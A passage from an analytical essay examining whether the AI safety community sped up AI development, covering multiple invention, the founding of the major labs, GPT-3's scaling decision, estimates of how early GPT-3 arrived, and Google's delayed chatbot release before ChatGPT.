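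AI methods may well have come near that figure in recent years, because important problems attract more people. Hill and Stein found that the proteins with the best citation prospects drew the most teams. Clancy concludes that the main body of knowledge is robust but its smaller offshoots are not, and that the fragile ideas are those whose importance becomes clear only afterward. By 2017 everyone in the field could see that better translation was valuable. Neural networks in 2005 and a huge set of labeled photographs in 2007 were closer to the fragile kind.

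Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* reports a much higher rate for major inventions. Potter took about 190 from Wikipedia's list of historic inventions between 1800 and 1970 and looked for other people who had described a workable version, seriously tried to build one, or succeeded. He found at least one such person for 105 inventions, and several successes or near-successes for 72. He tried to exclude copies, such as Thomas Hancock's vulcanized rubber, which Hancock developed after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's. Potter's sample is more relevant to AI than a random sample of scientific papers because AI is clearly important. But more than half of the inventions in it had no known alternative that worked or came close.

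Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable* cites a study of patent disputes by the economist Adam Jaffe, in which both parties could prove a working model within six months of each other in 45% of cases, and within a year in 70%. These short gaps may not be typical of inventions in general, because inventors whose nearest rival was ten years behind seldom end up in a priority dispute.

### Long delays and the bicycle

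Lists of simultaneous inventions leave out any invention that came a century later than it could have, because it produced no rival claimants or lawsuits. For example, the earliest evidence of the hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, over a thousand years after people learned to blow glass, according to an article in Asterisk magazine about a database of more than 1,550 technologies.

The bicycle is the most debated case. Crawford (2019) traced human-powered vehicles back to a sketch by the Venetian engineer Giovanni Fontana in the early 1400s. For the next four centuries inventors tried to build four-wheeled carriages, which were presumably too heavy to be practical. Karl von Drais, a forest official in Baden, tried that too from 1813, then in 1817 built a wooden two-wheeler that the rider pushed along with his feet at up to 12 miles an hour. Somebody added pedals by the 1860s at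 the latest. The pedals turned the front wheel directly, so around 1870 makers enlarged that wheel for speed, producing the penny-farthing, which was easy to fall off. John Starley sold the first successful bicycle with a chain in 1885, and John Dunlop added inflatable tires in 1888.

How long the world waited for the bicycle depends on which machine counts as one. Drais's machine needed only wood, iron and the idea of putting one wheel behind the other, so craftsmen could have made it centuries earlier. A bicycle that people would buy in large numbers probably needed good chains, light metal frames and rubber, most of which came in the nineteenth century. Crawford at first thought the deepest cause of the delay was economic and cultural. He later changed his mind in Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, where he measures the delay from when an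 invention is both technically possible and able to find a market. He expects a wait of some years for a recent invention and several decades for one from the eighteenth or nineteenth century, so the bicycle no longer surprises him.

His revision supports the defense, but it also makes the claim easier to satisfy, because a late arrival can always be explained by a missing market. This matters for AI because, before ChatGPT, it was far from obvious that anyone would pay for a general-purpose chatbot. If the market was the missing prerequisite, the company that revealed it did something that chips and published methods had not.

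Potter has also tried to measure the waits by asking Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to estimate when each of 166 inventions could first have appeared. In his essay, which (Roughly) Daily's *Great inventions are never, and great discoveries are seldom, the work of* reproduces at length, the earliest plausible date for 30 of the inventions was on average more than a century before the real one, and 29 of those 30 predate 1900. Of the 60 inventions after 1900, three-quarters came within ten years of the date when Claude judged them straightforward. Potter warns that these are an AI's best guesses. Even if they are right, "within ten years" does little to support the defense, since hardly any critic accuses the safety community of moving AI forward by more than a decade.

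### Replies to the inevitability argument

Drago, whose reply to Barnett and colleagues the Cosmos Institute published, accepts most of the evidence about twin inventions. He writes that civilizations converge on technologies "all the time" and agrees that most inventions depend on earlier ones. But he denies that this determines the order in which people develop technologies that are possible at the same technical level. His main example is renewable energy, which governments and investors funded for many years before it could compete with coal and oil. He also accuses his opponents of changing their claim, from saying that technologies appear almost spontaneously when conditions are right to saying this only of technologies that give a decisive advantage. He considers the second claim impossible to refute because people can decide afterward which technologies were decisive.

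Drago's complaint that the claim can't be refuted is fair if the claim is that AI would come at some point, but less fair if it is about dates, which can be tested against the gaps between rival teams. His renewable energy example shows that deliberate spending can bring a technology forward by a long way, which is what the accusers say happened with AI. But it gives no reason to think that the safety community's spending brought AI forward.

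Another critic of the Mechanize essay grants that the transistor had to precede the computer processor and that determinism is in many ways true, but he objects that a few people and moments have far more influence than the rest. He cites Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming American missiles a false alarm and declined to report it. He also notes that printers in China had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it had less effect there because Chinese needs thousands of characters. He concludes from such cases that small differences multiply over time, causing histories of technology to diverge.

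Petrov's decision mattered enormously, but it had no bearing on when anything was invented. The printing example is more relevant because it shows that having a technology is different from getting its effects. Societies that cannot see each other's work can be expected to drift apart, but AI researchers can see each other's work, and a group that falls behind catches up by reading it. The two critics disagree with Barnett and colleagues about when advanced AI arrives, its order relative to other technologies, and its form. Neither argues that it would never be developed without particular people.

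Kelly believes technological progress is inevitable but concedes that the form it takes is not. During the Second World War, six teams in four countries, working in secret, each derived the formula for whether a nuclear chain reaction will sustain itself. Only two of the teams used it in their experiments, while the rest treated it as theory, and one of those two built the bomb. The discovery was heavily overdetermined, but it still mattered greatly which team acted on it.

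### Publication and copying

In two natural experiments that Clancy describes, scientists who were cut off from each other's work did not reliably repeat each other's discoveries. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85%. The two sides' research topics moved further apart each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis spent 20 years on a problem that no colleague in the United States could help him with. When he asked a Soviet mathematician, he learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems.

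Machine learning researchers posted papers online for free, often before any journal had reviewed them, and many released their code. The Toronto group published AlexNet's design within months of the 2012 ImageNet contest, and the next year the winner and most of the leading entries used the same type of network. OpenAI built its first generative pre-trained model on the transformer a year after Google published it, and Google followed with BERT four months later.

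This speed only partly supports the defense. Open publication kept any laboratory from holding a method to itself for long, so removing one company in 2018 would have slowed the field little once the method was in print. But it also led most groups to follow the same few papers, so they were not independent causes of progress. Had Google kept the transformer secret, its competitors would have had to find it or something as good on their own, and the history of the Cold War mathematicians suggests that this can take a long time. The openness also did not last. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, hardware and training method, so competitors that wanted to match it had to work out for themselves the kind of details that researchers in 2017 could read for free.

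## Laboratories founded to build general AI and the bet on larger language models

OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 mattered only because the company was ahead of its competitors. It had pulled ahead in 2019 and 2020 by training a language model about ten times larger than anyone else's. By then the methods were public and anyone with enough money could buy the chips, so the overdetermination defense depends on how soon someone else would have made the same bet on larger models. Critics think it would have taken quite a while, because few organizations other than the three accused laboratories were aiming at AGI.

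### The three foundings

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who started LessWrong, at first wanted to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI but later concluded that it would probably kill everyone. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, describes Yudkowsky's influence on the early AI investments of Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. Yudkowsky also inspired one of DeepMind's founders and helped the company contact Thiel, whose venture fund became one of its first backers. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who shared Yudkowsky's fears, also invested, as did Elon Musk.

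DeepMind's founders did not get their plan from these investors. Shane Legg had written a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence before he started the company with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Horizons Ventures, the fund of Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing, also invested and had no particular tie to the safety community. DeepMind might therefore have found its first money elsewhere. But in 2010 few investors wanted a company with no product and a plan to build general AI, so the search could have taken a while.

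Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Musk and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, did not want Google to control AI. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. They and several others announced OpenAI that December. Altman was using the overdetermination argument as a reason to start a laboratory, rather than as a defense against blame.

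His own recollections make the argument harder to believe. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying "It's impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014" and that people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start an AGI effort. If so, no one else was ready to found OpenAI in his place. But founders tend to remember themselves as isolated, and Google had just paid hundreds of millions of dollars for a company with the same goal.

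In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". In the post, reproduced by the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), Altman credits Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funded and being critical in the decision to start OpenAI. The newsletter presents the post as a retort to Yudkowsky, who had been blaming Altman and his peers for humanity's coming end, so "more than anyone else" may be an exaggeration. The specific claims are more credible, since Hagey's account supports the one about DeepMind and Altman was one of the people who decided to start OpenAI.

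In 2017 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. A defender of the grant wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the funder wanted the board seat and a relationship with OpenAI, and did not think OpenAI especially needed the money. The grant was nearly a quarter of the roughly $130 million that OpenAI later said its nonprofit had received in total donations, but it was small beside the $1 billion Microsoft invested in 2019. The same defender thought the money mattered much less than the effective altruists who went to work at OpenAI, who he guessed had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years.

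Karnofsky has said that the grant was not one of the funder's worst, and that he doesn't accept that OpenAI has been bad for the world. He guesses that any company in its place would have cared less about the risks. He may be right, but his guess assumes that another company would have taken OpenAI's place, and it is more about how AI is developed than how soon it arrives.

The safety community's part in founding a laboratory is easiest to establish for Anthropic, where most of the people and much of the money came from the community or its close allies. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI after a dispute with its executives and started the company in 2021, saying they would put safety first. Tallinn led its first funding round, of $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, also took part,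 as did Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google.

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic can't be counted as replacements for one another, because the later laboratories depended on the earlier ones. Altman and Musk started OpenAI because Google owned DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders learned to build large language models at OpenAI. Without DeepMind, there might have been no OpenAI in 2015 to take its place.

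### From GPT to GPT-3

Researchers usually give a language model's size as its number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI's first GPT, which Alec Radford's team published in June 2018, had 117 million parameters and attracted little attention.

Dario Amodei, who then oversaw safety research at OpenAI, had his own reason for wanting a better language model. In 2017 one of his teams had taught a simulated figure to do backflips by asking people which attempts looked better, an early use of RLHF. Karen Hao, a journalist who interviewed him in 2019 and later wrote a book about OpenAI, reports that he wanted to move from this toy problem to a model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. The first GPT was too weak for that, so Radford assembled a larger and more varied set of text, and Amodei and other safety researchers trained progressively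 larger models on it. The result was GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019 and which had 1.5 billion parameters, about 13 times as many as the first GPT.

According to Hao, many people at OpenAI doubted that language models would lead anywhere until they saw GPT-2. Amodei came to think that making them larger might be the fastest path to AGI. He recognized that this could worsen the dangers OpenAI had already warned about, and concluded that the company should scale as fast as it could but hold back the release, which would give it lead time over its competitors. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them on one model, at a time when people considered a few dozen chips a large run.

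Some of his colleagues did not think it would work, and others preferred to grow the models gradually, which they considered more scientific and predictable. But the other leaders supported him for their own reasons. Ilya Sutskever wanted to test his belief in scaling transformers, Greg Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted to make the most ambitious attempt possible. In May 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters.

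Safety staff therefore pushed hardest for the jump, but they didn't make the decision alone. If Amodei and his circle had refused to take part, OpenAI would probably still have trained something larger than GPT-2, perhaps in the smaller steps that the skeptics wanted. Their refusal might also have left the company without its chips. Hao reports that Bill Gates was the last important skeptic of Microsoft's investment. OpenAI's video-game player and robotic hand hadn't impressed him, and he wanted an AI that could digest books and answer questions about them. In April 2019 researchers flew to Seattle to show him an enlarged GPT-2, which won him over just enough for the deal to go through.

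### The scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues published the measurements behind this confidence in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (January 2020). They trained many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and recorded each one's loss. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, and its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

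The loss fell in a regular way as the researchers increased the number of parameters, the amount of text or the compute. In the case of compute, *C*, the relationship was approximately

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. Suppose a model typically gives the right next piece a probability of 10%, which is a loss of 2.30. Ten times the compute lowers the loss to 2.05 and raises the typical probability to about 13%. A gain that small would persuade almost nobody to spend millions of dollars, but it was predictable. Some of the trends held over a more than ten-millionfold range, and details such as the network's depth and width made little difference within wide limits. OpenAI could use the losses of small, cheap models to estimate the loss of a model it had not yet built. The formula did not predict what a model with that loss could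 do, so the people who wanted GPT-3 still had to guess that lower loss would mean more useful abilities.

Four of the ten authors, Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, later helped found Anthropic. Open Philanthropy, a funder from the safety community, supported part of Kaplan's work, according to the acknowledgements of *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), a later paper he co-wrote.

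However, researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had found such laws more than two years before OpenAI. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) tested translation, language modeling, image processing and speech recognition. In all four, error fell as a power of the amount of training data, as it later did in OpenAI's experiments. They wrote that the results could guide the design of computing systems and showed the importance of continuing to scale computation. So the basic finding did not depend on the laboratories accused of accelerating AI.

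Yet Baidu did not act on the finding as OpenAI did. Its first language model of GPT-3's size, ERNIE 3.0 Titan, came out in December 2021, four years after its scaling paper and a year and a half after GPT-3. Part of the reason may be that its researchers had measured recurrent networks, which were hard to train at large sizes, whereas Kaplan and colleagues mostly measured transformers. A more general explanation is that a published scaling law is not much use until someone is willing to spend a lot of money training larger models.

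### Rivals' models before GPT-3

Other companies were also making their models larger. The table lists language models that were the largest of their kind when their developers announced them. It leaves out "sparse" models, which use only some of their parameters on each piece of text.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Parameters | Compared with the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | OpenAI | June 2018 | 117 million | |
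| BERT | Google | October 2018 | 340 million | 2.9x |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 4.4x |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | September 2019 | 8.3 billion | 5.5x |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion | 1.3x |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion | 1.5x |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 10x |

The three companies that set size records for language models between GPT-2 and GPT-3 raised the record about elevenfold in one year, for ordinary commercial and scientific reasons. If they had continued at that pace, somebody would have reached 175 billion parameters early in 2021, which suggests that GPT-3 was about eight months early.

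Parameter counts also exaggerate the jump. In January 2020 Google published Meena, a chatbot with only 2.6 billion parameters but an estimated 1.1×10^23 FLOP of training compute, more than a third of GPT-3's. Google was evidently willing to spend heavily on training a language model before it had seen GPT-3.

Still, some of these models were responses to OpenAI. Nvidia based Megatron-LM closely on GPT-2, and Epoch AI describes Meena as inspired by GPT. The growth of 2019 therefore does not show how fast the field would have moved without OpenAI. T5 is better evidence of an independent effort, because it grew out of Google's own research on the transformer and BERT, but it was 16 times smaller than GPT-3.

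### The models that matched GPT-3

The most careful account of who caught up with GPT-3 is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier completed in late 2022 after about 500 hours of research and exchanges with around 30 experts. He looked for dense models (those that use all their parameters for every input) that predict text one piece at a time and were trained with at least 10^23 FLOP. The table gives his estimates for the models he considered at least plausibly as good as GPT-3. It counts months from GPT-3's publication in May 2020 to the end of each model's training, because companies often held back finished models.

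| Model | Developer | Parameters | Months after GPT-3 | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 7 | better |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | 204 billion | 12 at most | perhaps as good |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs, Israel | 178 billion | about 12 | similar |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | about 14 | better |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur, China | 245 billion | about 14 | probably similar |
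| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, with a state-backed laboratory | 260 billion | about 16 | probably similar |
| PaLM | Google | 540 billion | about 18 | much better |
| OPT-175B | Meta | 175 billion | about 20 | similar |
| BLOOM | Hugging Face and many collaborators | 176 billion | 26 | similar |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, China | 130 billion | 27 | probably better |

Several of these comparisons are loose, particularly for the Korean and Chinese models, which worked mainly in languages other than English. A large model also did not necessarily perform as well as GPT-3. The Chinese company Huawei and its partners trained PanGu-alpha, which had about 200 billion parameters, on roughly 40 billion pieces of text, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3. Cottier is 90% confident that it was worse than GPT-3.

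Meta published OPT-175B, the first successful deliberate copy of GPT-3, 23 months after OpenAI's paper. The volunteer research group EleutherAI had tried to do the same but stopped at 20 billion parameters because it could not get enough chips. By contrast, graduate students at Brown University had replicated GPT-2 within months using free computing time from Google. GPT-3 was much harder to copy because it was much more expensive. Cottier estimates that its final training run cost $12 million, and that failed attempts and preliminary experiments brought the total to $49 million. Meta's final run two years later cost about $1.7 million, largely because chips had improved.

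As far as Cottier could tell, no university, very small company or government laboratory produced such a model entirely by itself in those two years. Every successful developer was either a company that did a significant amount of machine learning research and had more than $10 million, or a partnership that included such a company. Few organizations could therefore have replaced OpenAI in 2020, but some of them were very rich.

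### What the lags measure

DeepMind's seven-month lag, the most useful number in the table for defenders, runs from GPT-3's publication to the end of Gopher's training. Cottier thinks GPT-3 probably finished training in October 2019, which puts DeepMind about 14 months behind when both models are dated by the end of training. The lag between the two publications is about a year and a half, because DeepMind did not publish Gopher until December 2021.

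None of the three figures measures how long DeepMind would have taken if GPT-3 had never existed. Geoffrey Irving, a senior researcher on Gopher, told Cottier that DeepMind had begun to scale up language models soon after he arrived in October 2019, but that GPT-3 added "an organizational push". Irving had come from OpenAI's safety team. Hao reports that he brought a memo arguing for the benefits of scaling, and he wanted large models for alignment research. DeepMind, the quickest follower, was therefore another of the accused laboratories and was acting partly on the advice of a safety researcher from OpenAI, so it is a poor example of a laboratory that would have made the same progress without the safety community.

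Google is a better example because it is much richer and had invented the transformer. Cottier concludes that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips to build something like GPT-3, but were held back because they didn't know how useful such models would be or how predictably they would improve. A former Google engineer told him that laboratories like Google's clearly had the resources before OpenAI did, but she was unsure whether building such a model would have been a priority. She thought somebody else would inevitably have reached the same scale, though she could not make an educated guess about when.

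Hao gives more weight to Google's reluctance. She writes that after GPT-3, Jeff Dean, who led Google's research division, urged his colleagues to pool their chips for one giant model, but the company's leaders did not act on this until ChatGPT frightened them. In her view, only OpenAI, with its billionaire founders, its ideology and Altman's talent for raising money, would have made the bet when it did. Her account fits the companies' overall strategies better than it fits their research, since Google finished training PaLM, which had three times GPT-3's parameters, about a year before ChatGPT came out. But Google's researchers had been able to read about GPT-3 for a year and a half by then, so PaLM does not show that they would have built such a model as soon without OpenAI's example.

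The timing supports the view that most of the others were reacting to GPT-3. *SCSP's LLMs Tracker* (2023), from a US think tank on technology and national security, lists four models from October 2018 to the end of 2020, ending with GPT-3, and 25 from 2021. The list omits several models, including GPT-2 and Turing-NLG, and some of the 2021 models were small or specialized, but the rise is too steep for selection to explain. Cottier notes that nobody outside OpenAI announced a GPT-3-like model until a year after GPT-3, although a year was more than enough time to build one. If other companies had been about to build one independently, he would have expected at least one to publish sooner.

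Followers also had a much easier job than they would have had without GPT-3. They could read how OpenAI had built its model, and they knew the money would not be wasted. EleutherAI copied GPT-3's training settings, which by Cottier's estimate saved it about a month of work. Nvidia improved and published software for training on thousands of chips at once, and several of the followers used it. These lags therefore understate the delay, as the gaps between research teams do. They would overstate it if a company that saw GPT-3 come out held back a similar model to make it larger or more distinctive. Cottier considers this less likely than not, because he would have expected such a company to publish within about six months, and none did.

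He made two numerical estimates of the difference. The first was an average of three answers to when experts would have expected a model with GPT-3's training compute, weighted by how much he trusted each. The average trend in compute pointed to June 2022, 25 months after GPT-3 appeared. Language models near the frontier often had ten times the compute of the average trend, and adjusting for this gave a date only two months after GPT-3. A researcher at a safety laboratory thought GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories in this direction about a year early.

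0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

Cottier gives a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months. The estimate depends on weights he set by his own judgment, and GPT-3 would hardly be early under the method he trusts most.

For the second estimate, he asked how long another developer would have taken to find either the scaling laws or a model with GPT-3's abilities if OpenAI had published neither. He estimated six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months, and acknowledges that many of his conclusions rest on argument and intuition rather than evidence. Six months is probably too low, because every company took longer than that to produce a comparable model even after reading about GPT-3, and he thinks GPT-3 arrived 11 months ahead of expectations. A year or somewhat more seems a better guess for a model of GPT-3's size, given how much Nvidia, Google and Microsoft had already increased the size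 of their models. A delay of many years is hard to reconcile with Meena and T5.

A senior member of OpenAI's staff told the researcher Toby Shevlane that the company had delayed the GPT-3 paper by some months, partly out of concern about speeding up AGI, and that the wait was nerve-racking because another team might publish first. Cottier could not tell whether this fear was justified. If it was, the defense gains some support. If not, OpenAI published sooner than it needed to because it believed AI progress was overdetermined, and so helped start the race it feared.

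### A small share of AI work and a large share of AGI work

In 2026, members of the safety community were still arguing about how to reconcile the founding of these laboratories with the small number of people involved. One participant in a LessWrong discussion explained this by noting that the community did a large share of the work aimed at AGI, though only a small share of AI work in general.

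The safety community's share of AI work depends on whether it is measured against the whole field or only the effort to build general AI. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 people were working on AI in 2015, that 200 of them were trying to build general AI, and that half of those 200 came from the safety community. Removing the community would take away 1% of the field and barely affect work on translation or image recognition, but it would halve the effort aimed at AGI. Nobody has measured the real shares, and they would depend a good deal on who counts as a member. The history of language models is consistent with the general idea. Companies without an AGI goal enlarged their models in smaller steps, while the tenfold step came from a laboratory that believed this path would eventually lead to AGI.

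The same participant then argued that the effect should be much weaker from now on. AGI is "now in the water supply" for the laboratories and for many machine learning researchers, so one more person who enters the field out of concern for safety joins a large crowd. On this view, the community's past acceleration of AI is a poor guide to how much its new recruits will speed it up.

Another participant disagreed on two points. The first was that helping to create AGI laboratories should itself count as capabilities work. They argued that OpenAI and Anthropic account for a huge proportion of the past decade's progress, so if the safety community gets part of the credit for them, its share of all AI work was also large. This is reasonable for Anthropic, but for OpenAI it risks crediting the company's whole output to one group among its founders and staff.

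The second point was that many researchers now talk about AGI only because it has become socially acceptable. In this participant's opinion, most of them, even at OpenAI and DeepMind, still do not take seriously the possibility of AI that improves itself or far exceeds human abilities. People who think for themselves about where the technology is heading speed up its development by laying out a roadmap that others can follow, and Anthropic's willingness to do this helped it catch up from very far behind. Irving's memo is a fair example of such a roadmap, but Anthropic's success has other possible explanations, including its founders' earlier work building GPT-3. The first participant was open to persuasion but wanted better theoretical arguments or data.

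AGI's new popularity can't excuse what happened in 2015 or 2019, even if it has made additional safety researchers replaceable. The argument that these researchers matter less now assumes that they mattered more then, when most of the field was not trying to build AGI.

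## Technology companies' money before and after ChatGPT

Big technology companies began spending money on neural networks years before OpenAI or Anthropic had products. Defenders can document this cause of AI progress better than the others because companies publish their accounts. But the accounts don't show whether executives would have funded the same kind of AI, or released it as soon, without the accused labs.

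### Researchers, laboratories and chips

In 2011 Jeff Dean, Greg Corrado and Andrew Ng started Google Brain, a project to train neural networks on Google's huge stock of computers. Ng was one of the Stanford researchers who had tested gaming cards two years earlier.

A few months after AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest, Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever formed a company with no products and auctioned it. Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* (2021) describes the sale. Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bid by email, and DeepMind, then a small start-up, soon dropped out. Hinton stopped the bidding at $44 million and chose Google. So the three big companies were willing to pay millions of dollars per researcher in 2012, before OpenAI existed and when DeepMind could not afford to compete with them.

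Facebook hired Yann LeCun to start an AI laboratory in December 2013. Baidu opened a deep learning institute the same year and hired Andrew Ng in 2014 to run its research. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for roughly $500 million (Goldman 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). The companies wanted AI for ordinary uses such as recognizing speech, sorting photographs and choosing advertisements.

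Google's chips came out of the same business needs. Around 2013 its engineers worked out that if people used voice search for a few minutes a day, the company might have to double its data centers to run the neural networks. They designed the TPU to avoid this and had it working in data centers by 2015. The first version could only run neural networks, but the second, announced in 2017, could also train them.

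The best evidence that companies would have wanted AI chips without ChatGPT comes from just before its release. In October 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, told investors that it expected to spend $34 billion to $39 billion on equipment and buildings in 2023, and that AI capacity accounted for nearly all of the increase over 2022. Meta wanted the AI mainly to choose the posts, videos and advertisements that people see. It was evidently going to buy many AI chips whatever OpenAI did, and the same chips can train language models. But investors hated the plan. Meta's shares lost about a quarter of their value the day after the announcement, and the company lowered the figure a few months later. Without a product that excited investors, companies might have found it harder to keep raising their spending.

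### The chatbot Google kept back

Google had a chatbot before OpenAI did. It described Meena in January 2020 and announced LaMDA, which it developed from Meena, in May 2021. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) explains that developers had previously trained large language models mostly on formal text, whereas Google trained LaMDA on 1.56 trillion words of informal text and conversations. People then labeled whether its replies were sensible, specific, interesting, safe and supported by outside sources.

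Google used these labels to teach LaMDA to score its own replies. For each user message, the model produced several answers, discarded those it scored as unsafe and gave the best remaining one. It could also look up facts with separate tools. So Google, too, used people's judgments to improve a chatbot, although without reinforcement learning.

LaMDA was not entirely independent of the accused laboratories. The paper *LaMDA* (2022) cites OpenAI's papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws, and its acknowledgments include Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who had moved to Google. But Google's earlier chatbot, Meena, came before GPT-3, so Google would probably have had a decent chatbot by 2022 even if OpenAI had stopped at GPT-2.

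Google did not let the public use LaMDA freely. According to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*, an employee asked at a company meeting in December 2022 whether Google had missed its chance. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean answered that a company of Google's size had to move "conservatively" because of the "reputational risk". PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that Pichai later said the internal LaMDA he saw was "a lot more toxic" than the limited version Google showed in 2022 in an app called AI Test Kitchen.

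Google also had a commercial reason to hesitate. It earns most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and Android Authority's *Google might be hitting the panic button to protect Search from ChatGPT* noted that a Google chatbot could take business away from those advertisements.

Google's co-founder Sergey Brin was more critical of the company. In a December 2025 talk recorded in Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), he said that Google "for sure messed up" by investing too little in the years after the transformer paper. In the fuller quotation in Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*, he adds that Google was "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots say dumb things, and that OpenAI "ran with it". Brin was speaking with hindsight, three years after Google lost its lead, but his account agrees with what Pichai and Dean told employees at the time.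 It also agrees with the former Google engineer who told Cottier that Google had the resources for a model like GPT-3 but perhaps didn't make it a priority.

Google stood to profit from AI, but its search profits gave it a reason to wait. A start-up with little reputation to lose and no search business had more to gain from releasing a chatbot. This weakens the defense's claim that rich companies would have driven AI forward because they stood to profit.

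A usable chatbot could also have come from companies other than Google. Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer, and Daniel De Freitas, who led the work on Meena, left Google in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022. Meta had put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 online that August. In November it released Galactica, a model for scientific writing, and took down the public demonstration after three days because it produced confident nonsense. These releases make it hard to believe that the public would have waited many years for a usable chatbot, but none of them set off an investment boom, so releasing one was not enough to change how companies spent.

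### What human feedback added to ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and anyone could open an account and use it for free. Fortune compared it with the iPhone, which changed the market even though it was not the first smartphone.

The model behind it was an improved version of GPT-3, which had been available to developers since 2020. A raw language model continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question by writing more questions. OpenAI had dealt with this in InstructGPT, a set of models it described in early 2022, using RLHF in three steps:

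1. Contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and engineers trained the model to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and engineers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict these rankings.
3. Engineers adjusted the first model by trial and error, so that it produced more of the answers that the reward model scored highly.

The reward model gives each answer a score, *r*. The difference between two scores determines the probability that a person would prefer answer A to answer B:

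P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Engineers choose the reward model's numbers so that these probabilities fit the contractors' rankings as closely as possible.

Contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model, which was trained with this method, to those of GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Yet the extra training took less than 2% of the compute that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Any company that already had a large language model could therefore have achieved much of what made ChatGPT useful if it had thought to try the method.

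OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way but added conversations to the examples. Altman said it had a million users after five days. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023 and said they could not recall a consumer internet application growing faster. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in late 2025, according to Goldman.

### How soon Google would have followed

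News reports in December 2022 said that Google's management had declared a "code red". Pichai reportedly redirected several teams, and on February 6, 2023 he announced a test version of a chatbot, later open to the public as Bard. Fortune (2023) reported that Google had been forced to move fast to keep up with OpenAI. The announcement came 68 days after ChatGPT's release, too short a time to build such a system from nothing, so Google must already have had some of the technology and needed a reason to release it.

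Pichai said in 2025 that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". No other witness was in a better position to know, but he had an obvious motive for saying that Google was nearly ready, and he did not sound close to launching when he spoke to employees in December 2022. The evidence fits a delay of a year or more about as well as a delay of a few months.

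He also told an interviewer that the most important competitive signal came from coding, where engineers could see how much better each GPT model was than the last, as PPC Land reported. If this is right, Google's leaders would have noticed the progress even without a popular chatbot. But OpenAI made the models the engineers were comparing, so his account reduces the importance of ChatGPT but not of OpenAI.

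Google's later recovery shows that it had lacked little except the decision. In December 2025 Altman declared his own "code red" because Google's Gemini models were gaining on ChatGPT.

### The Claude that Anthropic did not release

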